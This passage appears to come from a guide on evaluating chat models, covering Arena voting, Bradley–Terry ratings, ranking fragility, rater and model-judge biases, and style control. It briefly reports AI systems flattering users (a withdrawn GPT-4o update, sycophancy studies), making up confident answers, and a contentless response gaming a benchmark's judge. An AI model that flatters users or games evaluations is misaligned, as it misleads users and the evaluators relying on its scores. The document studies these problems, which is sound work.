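To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts rejudge a random sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model was which. They spent three to five minutes on each contest and checked facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on the Llama-2-13B contests and 79% on the GPT-3.5-Turbo contests.

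Chiang and colleagues consider this good agreement, but the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82% to 89% of the comparisons. A voter who always picked it without reading anything would have agreed with the experts about that often (ignoring ties). The study therefore provides little evidence about whether voters and experts agree when both models are strong, and those votes decide the top of the leaderboard.

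The voters also preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama less often (81%) than the two experts did (87% and 89%). Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If such mistakes are random, they move win rates towards 50% but don't change the order of the models. A preference that voters share, such as for longer or more neatly formatted answers, can also change the order.

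### The Bradley–Terry formula

A win rate means little unless you know the opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gets around this by giving each chat model a single strength, a positive number *s*. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 2, A wins 60% of the time. Strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. Leaderboards convert strengths to ratings with R = 400 × log₁₀ *s*, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *s*_A and substituting the ratings gives

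P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning. The scale comes from the Elo system used in chess, and people often call Arena's ratings Elo scores. Arena originally used an Elo method but switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any predictions, so a leaderboard has to fix one model at an arbitrary value. Huang and colleagues report that Arena set an early Mixtral model at 1,114. The reward model that OpenAI trained for InstructGPT uses the same formula, but with contractors' rankings instead of votes.

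A program finds the ratings by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. If A won *w* of *n* votes against B, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *w*), where *p* is the chance that A wins a single vote. This is largest when *p* = *w*/*n*. With more than two models, the program multiplies these terms for every pair and adjusts all the ratings together to maximize the product. At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

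Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so each rating gap is 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. A is then about 141 points ahead of C. Its odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so it should win about 69% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. With only 100 votes for each compared pair, the 95% interval for this prediction is wide, from about 56% to 80%.

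Suppose the evaluator does compare A with C, and A wins only 60 of 100. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The best fit places neighbouring models 47 points apart, which predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. All three predictions differ from the observed 60%, but the leaderboard would not show this because it lists only one number per model.

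### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a model is equally strong on every prompt. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and used a model as the judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 23 points. The samples were small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An overall rating averages over the prompts people happened to submit, so the gap on the advice service's tenancy questions will probably be different.

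The rating formula also assumes that the models have a consistent order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

The choice of pairs affects the ratings whenever the formula doesn't fit the votes perfectly. A model that does unusually well against weak opponents will get a higher rating if it is often paired with them. To limit this, Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on pairs that Arena shows more often. Nobody can make a similar correction for visitors who read two dull answers and leave without voting, because their opinions aren't recorded.

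Finally, a chain of comparisons has to connect all the models. If the evaluator compares A only with B and C only with D, the evaluator can't tell from the votes whether A is better than C. A model that has won every comparison, or lost every one, has no finite rating, because a more extreme value would always fit the data better.

### How many votes a gap needs

The probability of detecting a real difference of a given size is called the power of a test. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisive votes needed between two models is approximately

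*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²,

where *p* is the stronger model's true win rate.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the stronger model | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 38,000 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | about 27 |

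Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes. The table counts only decisive votes, so if a third of all votes are ties, the evaluator needs 3,600 votes to get 2,400 decisive ones. The table also assumes that the two models face each other directly. If each faces only a third model of similar strength, the total rises about fourfold, so a company choosing between two models should compare them head to head.

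The gaps at the top of Arena's leaderboard are small. In the week of 16 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A lead of 7 points corresponds to a win rate of 51.0%, counting ties as half a win. Even against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 29th with 1482 points, the leader should win only about 56% of the time. For someone choosing a model, its price or how well it answers their own questions may well matter more than a 45-point gap.

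Even tens of thousands of votes leave a margin of error of several points. IT之家 reported a rating of 1509 ± 6 for Claude Fable 5 in early August, from 17,799 votes, and 1507 ± 5 a month later, from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 was then 2 points behind, with a margin of 4 points from 72,099 votes. The margin for the difference between the two models was therefore about 6 points, three times the difference.

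### When the same people vote repeatedly

All these calculations treat each vote as independent, but a person's votes tend to resemble each other. A tenant who likes short answers will probably choose the terser model every time, so the tenth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

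where *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 (an invented value). If 240 people cast ten votes each, their 2,400 votes are worth about 1,260 independent ones. If 48 people cast 50 each, the same number of votes is worth only about 410. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking each person for more votes.

An evaluator with several votes from the same people can use a bootstrap to get an interval that accounts for this. They draw people at random from the list of voters, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. They then refit the ratings using all the votes of each person drawn, and record the gap between the models' ratings. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. Like repeated answers to one benchmark question, GDPval's nine comparisons per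 task are not independent, so its 1,980 comparisons per model carry less information than 1,980 independent ones would.

Users in Chiang and colleagues' data cast an average of 2.7 votes each, though a few may have cast far more. The paper's formulas for confidence intervals add up individual votes without grouping them by user, so the published intervals were probably somewhat too narrow.

### Two votes out of 57,477

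Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a historical set of Arena votes, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

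| Data | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 votes | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 games | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 votes | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 votes | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 matches | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 votes | 2.7% |

Both Arena votes were losses by one of the GPT-4 versions to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how unexpected it is. A model has a predicted 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent but a nearly 100% chance of beating a much weaker one, so a loss to the weaker opponent lowers its rating more.

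Huang and colleagues chose these votes because removing them would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order, so the result doesn't show that Arena's votes are worthless. When two competitors are almost level, very little evidence decides which of them comes first, even if that evidence is reliable. Nobody disputes who won the basketball games, yet removing 17 of them would change the top team.

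MT-Bench was much more robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully designed questions may be the reason. But it compared only six models, and GPT-4 may simply have been further ahead of the runner-up.

The influential votes are worth reading because they may be errors or nonsense. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the two Arena votes, and it labelled both as atypical of what users prefer. That is not by itself a good reason to delete them, because an evaluator who removes odd votes after seeing their effect on the ranking can choose the winner.

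Ranks should therefore come with the uncertainty in the ratings. Chiang and colleagues rank one model below another only if the intervals around their ratings don't overlap, so several models can share first place. By this rule, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tied in September. Huang and colleagues found that even rankings based on intervals can be fragile, because removing a few votes was sometimes enough to make a sole leader lose that status. It is more informative to give the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, along with the rating gap and the number of votes.

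A model's rank can also shift by several places when its rating barely changes. IT之家 listed Kimi K3.1 Pro in 24th place with 1485 points in mid-November. A week later, it was in 29th place with 1482 points.

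## What human raters reward besides quality

Ratings built from votes show which models people prefer, but not why. Suppose a tenant asks two models about the notice clause in their lease and mentions hoping to leave at the end of January. Model A replies in two plain sentences that the earliest date is 31 March. Model B writes six paragraphs with headings and bold dates, and assures the tenant that January is fine. If the tenant votes for B, the evaluator can't tell from the vote whether the reason was B's length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the tenant.

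People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and checking a date in a response takes far more effort than seeing that the response is long and neatly laid out.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training imitation models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had shared online. They then hired 71 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. The raters didn't know which answer was ChatGPT's, and each prompt got three ratings.

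The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. This suggests that they saw little difference between the two models. It doesn't mean that they preferred the imitation model, because the percentage includes ties, as GDPval's figures do.

Benchmarks showed a large gap between ChatGPT and the model trained to imitate it. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after. The training didn't improve scores on MMLU or programming problems either.

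The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second attempt (83%). In one example, a user asks how one machine learning method improves on another. The imitation model gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is completely wrong.

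The conclusion about raters has held up better than the claim about imitation in the paper's title. Even in 2023, training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model into a chat model. The best agent closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and the chat version made by its developer, NVIDIA, across 12 benchmarks. Fine-tuning can therefore add much more than style, but an evaluator can't tell from votes alone whether it has.

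### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which errors affect people's ratings. One group of paid online workers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors did.

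In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write in different ways, for example authoritatively or cautiously. Workers again marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
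| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The workers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. The workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so a lack of permission or tools doesn't explain why they missed so much. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for every type of error, too little to pay for much research.

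The researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, or about 60 of each if they split them evenly. With so few, the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

Confidence also helped in later studies, within limits. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, more detail and a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's position, but overly definite language could put them off. *The State of HUMAINE* measures the effect on votes in a continuing comparison of chat models run by Prolific, which recruits people for research. The comparison had 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by June 2026. Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence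 were slightly less popular. A difference of one standard deviation multiplied their odds of winning by 0.91, which would lower an even chance of winning to about 48%.

### Agreement and flattery

Many people enjoy talking to a model that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The flattering AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% in an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

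Flattery has a smaller effect on votes. Prolific had a language model score conversations for flattery and for how well each answer achieved the user's goal. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, one standard deviation more flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.12, raising an even chance of winning to 53%. Achieving the goal had a larger effect, with one standard deviation multiplying the odds by 1.28 and raising an even chance to 56%. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people showed no clear preference for flattery, choosing the more flattering of two answers about half the time.

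A model may agree with a user because the user is right rather than to flatter them, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated votes by whether the user's claim was valid, again with a language model as the grader. In 12,759 votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. For valid factual claims, where agreeing is the correct response, the gap was 14.2 points. It was largest, at 23.4 points, for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, where the model should have objected.

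The same kind of claim produced a gap of −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, designed for studying differences in values. So people don't always reward bad agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it depends on who votes, which examples they see and how the evaluator asks the question.

Even a small preference for flattery can matter if a developer trains a model on votes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on user feedback and flattered users too much.

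### Refusals

People rarely vote for refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which ethical refusals had a win rate of 8%, compared with 36% for other answers. The analysis didn't adjust for differences between the prompts that models refuse and the ones they answer.

Kireyev avoided this problem by using the fact that a model may refuse a prompt one day and answer a nearly identical one the next. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other half showed no clear effect. This is better evidence that the refusal itself puts people off, although it measures whether users continue the conversation, not which answer they would vote for.

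Voters may punish a justified refusal as severely as a needless one, though only the needless one deserves to lose. If the tenant doesn't say when the tenancy began, a good model will decline to name a leaving date and ask for the starting date. A worse model will assume a starting date and give a precise answer, which may look more helpful. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people thought the AI was more confident when it made up an answer than when it refused.

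### Style control, step by step

Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from a rating. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced it in *Does style matter?* (August 2024) after people asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

The method extends the Bradley–Terry formula. For every vote, a program counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

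(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The program rescales these differences so that one unit is a standard deviation, and adds them to the formula:

log odds that A beats B = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄.

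Each *β* is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, each *z* is one of the four style differences, and each *γ* is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The program finds *β* and *γ* together by maximum likelihood. The adjusted rating comes from *β* alone and estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

The program can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in style. A model that usually writes long answers sometimes gives a shorter answer than its opponent, and the votes on those answers help show how much length matters.

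In its style control analysis, LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. On the usual rating scale, a one-unit advantage in length adds about 43 points. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 70 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. Length would account for 43 of those points, and the remaining 27 correspond to a win rate of about 54%.

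The adjustment moved several well-known models of the time:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control has been the default view on Arena since May 2025. Evaluators who use it should estimate the weights from their own votes, because the weights vary between groups of voters. For *RSI Arena*, which mainly compared ten newly trained models, Huang and colleagues collected votes at a conference and online. In the first round, they estimated a weight of 0.294 for list items, almost ten times Arena's figure. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Style control reduced the lead of NVIDIA's chat model over the best of the ten from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161)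 to 1 point (1,095 to 1,094).

### When style is part of the answer

Style control can take away credit that a model has earned, because good style can make an answer better and length can come from substance. A tenant writing a notice letter may be less likely to miss a step in a numbered list than in a paragraph, and a bold deadline is harder to overlook. For length, LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

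*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, which is only weak evidence for it because their expectations come partly from other rankings.

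Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked whether the adjusted ranking agreed better with benchmarks, and found that it didn't. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking and 0.703 with the adjusted one. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the adjustment made the ranking a better or worse guide to ability.

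The adjustment also doesn't account for style features that nobody has measured. Arena's four original features don't include flattery or a confident tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but Arena warns that the results may still reflect features they left out. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers on Compar:IA with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win, even after accounting for length and formatting. A varied vocabulary might be a matter of style, or a sign that the answer is more specific.

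The best reply to both objections is to treat style control as a test of how much a ranking depends on presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If model A leads in both, its lead doesn't come only from the measured style features. If it leads only in the raw ranking, the evaluator has to decide whether its formatting helps the people who will use the model.

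An experiment can test more directly whether formatting helps readers. The tenants' advice service could randomly assign tenants to see the same answer with or without its headings and bold type, then ask them to name the leaving date. If formatting helps tenants find the date, the service has no reason to remove the effect of formatting from its ratings.

### Who votes and what they ask

The advice service also needs to know whether other people's votes apply to its tenants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the first large HUMAINE study, which compared 28 models using 23,404 paid participants from the UK and the US. The team recruited them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous models at once.

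Rankings varied most with the raters' age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. However, many of the 28 models were nearly level, so a small difference in opinion could move a model several places.

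That helps reconcile this result with Prolific's later report that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Suppose 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer A to B. Knowing someone's age would barely help you predict their vote, yet A would win among younger people and lose among older people. A service for older tenants should care about the group result, even though that result can't predict what any one tenant will like.

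Voters also ask about different things. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 12.9% of conversations were about health and 8.8% about sport, and most were requests for information. A chat about football offers little evidence of whether a model can be trusted. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall.

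A conversation's topic may also affect how much style matters. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 44% higher odds of winning in conversations about law and 15% higher odds in conversations about education. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against relying much on the ranking of topics, because the estimates for smaller groups are imprecise. They also found that bold type mattered far less when the user had sent several messages before voting (7% higher odds, compared with 30% after a single message), though people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't.

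Differences like these could explain why studies have found different effects of length. Longer answers usually won in the *RSI Arena* study, but Prolific found they were slightly less likely to win. Prolific's participants had to hold a conversation with both models, and they may have lost patience with long replies that a conference visitor would only skim.

### Votes as evidence of accuracy

A vote records which answer someone preferred, which is only indirect evidence of which answer was accurate. Still, in the *RSI Arena* study, the models that had improved most on benchmarks generally got higher ratings from people, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The study compared only ten models, though, and the one with the best score on the AIME mathematics exam came eighth in the human ratings.

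The advice service can test whether its voters spot the errors that matter. It could take 100 correct answers about notice periods, copy each with only the date changed, and ask volunteers with the lease in front of them to choose between the two versions. If they pick the correct one 95 times, their votes are good evidence about dates. A score of 55 is compatible with guessing, and the service would then have to check the dates itself.

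## Using a model as the judge instead of people

Votes are slow to collect. Grading one model in GDPval took about a year of expert work, and a small advice service might wait weeks for a few hundred tenants to vote. A model judge, a language model that chooses between answers in place of a person, can make the same comparisons in minutes, so developers can test every new version of a model. The judge can also explain each choice, though the explanation may be wrong. When GPT-4 compared the answers about bond purchases, it praised the accuracy of a reply that contained a basic error.

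### The judging procedure

The evaluator writes a judging prompt that contains the user's question, the two answers, the criteria and the permitted verdicts. For tenancy questions, the evaluator might instruct the judge to prioritize a correct date over good presentation and to call a tie if neither answer is better. If the evaluator knows the right answer, they can include it as a reference. Many judging prompts also include an instruction to answer the question before judging the two answers.

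The evaluator gives the judge model each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. The evaluator then calculates a win rate the same way as for human votes, for example by counting each tie as half a win.

Comparing every pair gets expensive with many models, since 20 models make 190 pairs. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, avoids this by comparing each model only with a fixed baseline. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used an early GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge rated each pair of answers in both orders on a five-point scale, which made 1,000 judgments per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned these into win rates. Testing one model cost about $20. The baseline should be neither very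 strong nor very weak, because if it beats nearly every model, the results give little information about which of the losers is better.

A judge can also score one answer at a time, as GPT-4 did for the MT-Bench scores quoted earlier. This needs fewer calls, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that the scores may shift when the judge changes.

### Early results from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

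The case for model judges rests largely on a 2023 result. On first answers in MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties, and GPT-4's also leaves out the pairs on which it reversed its verdict. With those included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to almost 100% for pairs with very different win rates.

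Li and colleagues compared whole rankings instead. Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models in April 2024 had a 93.2% correlation with Arena's. The better-known figure of 98.6% comes from a comparison on hard English prompts in which both rankings used style control. MT-Bench's ranking correlated almost as well, at 89.9%, but its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

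### Why a high correlation says little about two close models

The usual rank correlation, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a judge ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is one place off, so Σ*d*² is 20 and the correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985. The judge has picked the wrong winner in all ten of those pairs, including the one at the top. The correlation is high because most of the 190 pairs are far apart and easy to order.

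A stricter check measures agreement with people only on closely rated pairs of models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) does this for pairs whose Arena ratings are close but whose confidence intervals don't overlap, so people's preference is still clear.

High correlations aren't guaranteed either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared Arena's ranking with rankings made by model judges, each using a different baseline. The average Kendall's tau was 0.48, which means that, without ties, a judge's ranking and Arena's put about 74% of pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance.

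Errors on close pairs matter more for some purposes than for others. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 nano did so for 78%. Yet their rankings matched teachers' rankings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker conclude that reversals on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. This finding doesn't help someone choosing between two close models, because the only pair they have to judge is a close one.

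### Position

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers, showing each pair in both orders. With an unbiased judge, each position would win half the time. One position won 69% of the time with the small Qwen 3 8B, 58% with GPT-5.4 and barely over 50% with Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, so running it again in the same order would not have exposed this bias.

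A judge that is fair on one task may not be fair on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly neutral in that test, at 54%. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that judges usually favoured the summary next to the article being summarised. When their four judges had to pick a winner, they chose differently in the two orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. Combining an "equal" option with reflection before the verdict cut this disagreement by 44% to 65%.

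The order in which the two answers appear still affects newer judges. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model gave the same verdict in both orders for between 54% and 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either model, but a pair whose verdict reverses is counted as a tie and adds no information about which model is better.

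### Length and AlpacaEval's correction

In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. After the researchers made the models keep to a set length, the slightly longer summary won 57%. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one judging prompt and warn against generalising from it.

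A judge may prefer a longer answer because it is better or just because it is longer, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the two explanations separately. Three of its five judges preferred padded answers that were no more complete than the originals, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All five could recognise when a longer answer was more complete.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, corrects for length with a regression. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model its verdicts as

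log odds that *m* beats *b* = (*θ*_m − *θ*_b) + *φ* tanh(Δ/σ) + (*ψ*_m − *ψ*_b)*γ*_x.

The first term is the difference in strength between model *m* and baseline *b*. In the second, Δ is the difference in length, σ is its standard deviation, and *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, a program sets the length term to zero, turns the remaining log odds for each instruction into a probability, and averages the probabilities. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

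As an invented example that leaves out the instruction term, suppose the strength term is −0.2, *φ* is 0.6 and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. The log odds of a win are then −0.2 + 0.46 = 0.26, a win rate of 56%. Without the length term they are −0.2, a win rate of 45%, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from length.

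The correction made the benchmark much harder to inflate with long answers. When a GPT-4 Turbo model was asked to be concise, its raw win rate was 22.9%, compared with 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. With the correction, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Like style control for human votes, the correction can also remove credit for useful detail. It doesn't fix a judge's other weaknesses either, since *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same contentless response to every prompt achieved a corrected win rate of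 86.5%.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge that often picks answers from its own model family may do so because those answers are better. To separate self-preference from answer quality, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, while judges from three other families gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points, although Yi's answers scored much lower overall.

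All four families showed the effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten were typically about 1.1 points apart, so the bias could easily change their order. The four families were open models from 2024, however. In *AgentLens* (2026), which compared programming agents built on newer models, changing the judge shifted scores by about 4% of the scale. Some borderline decisions changed, but both judges preferred the same agent on average.

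Self-preference may come partly from familiarity, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking how often the judge picks an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only if the judge picks its own wrong answers more often than that is there evidence of self-preference. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't being tested, or several judges from different families.

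### Checking hard answers

Model judges can also accept wrong answers. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including some it could solve by itself. When they had it solve the question separately first and then gave it that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

*JudgeBench* (2024) consists of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge picked the correct answer in about 57% of them, little better than guessing. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge's agreement with people's preferences is a poor guide to how often it picks the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people, but 20th on JudgeBench.

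Model judges may still make mistakes on graduate-level proofs. *GTBench* (2026) suggests that its judge missed subtle errors in definitions that experts noticed, though the evidence comes from only a few topics. A good reference helps here too. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof and a marking scheme, and two cheap models matched people's pass or fail decisions about as well as leading models did.

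### Calibrating the judge against people

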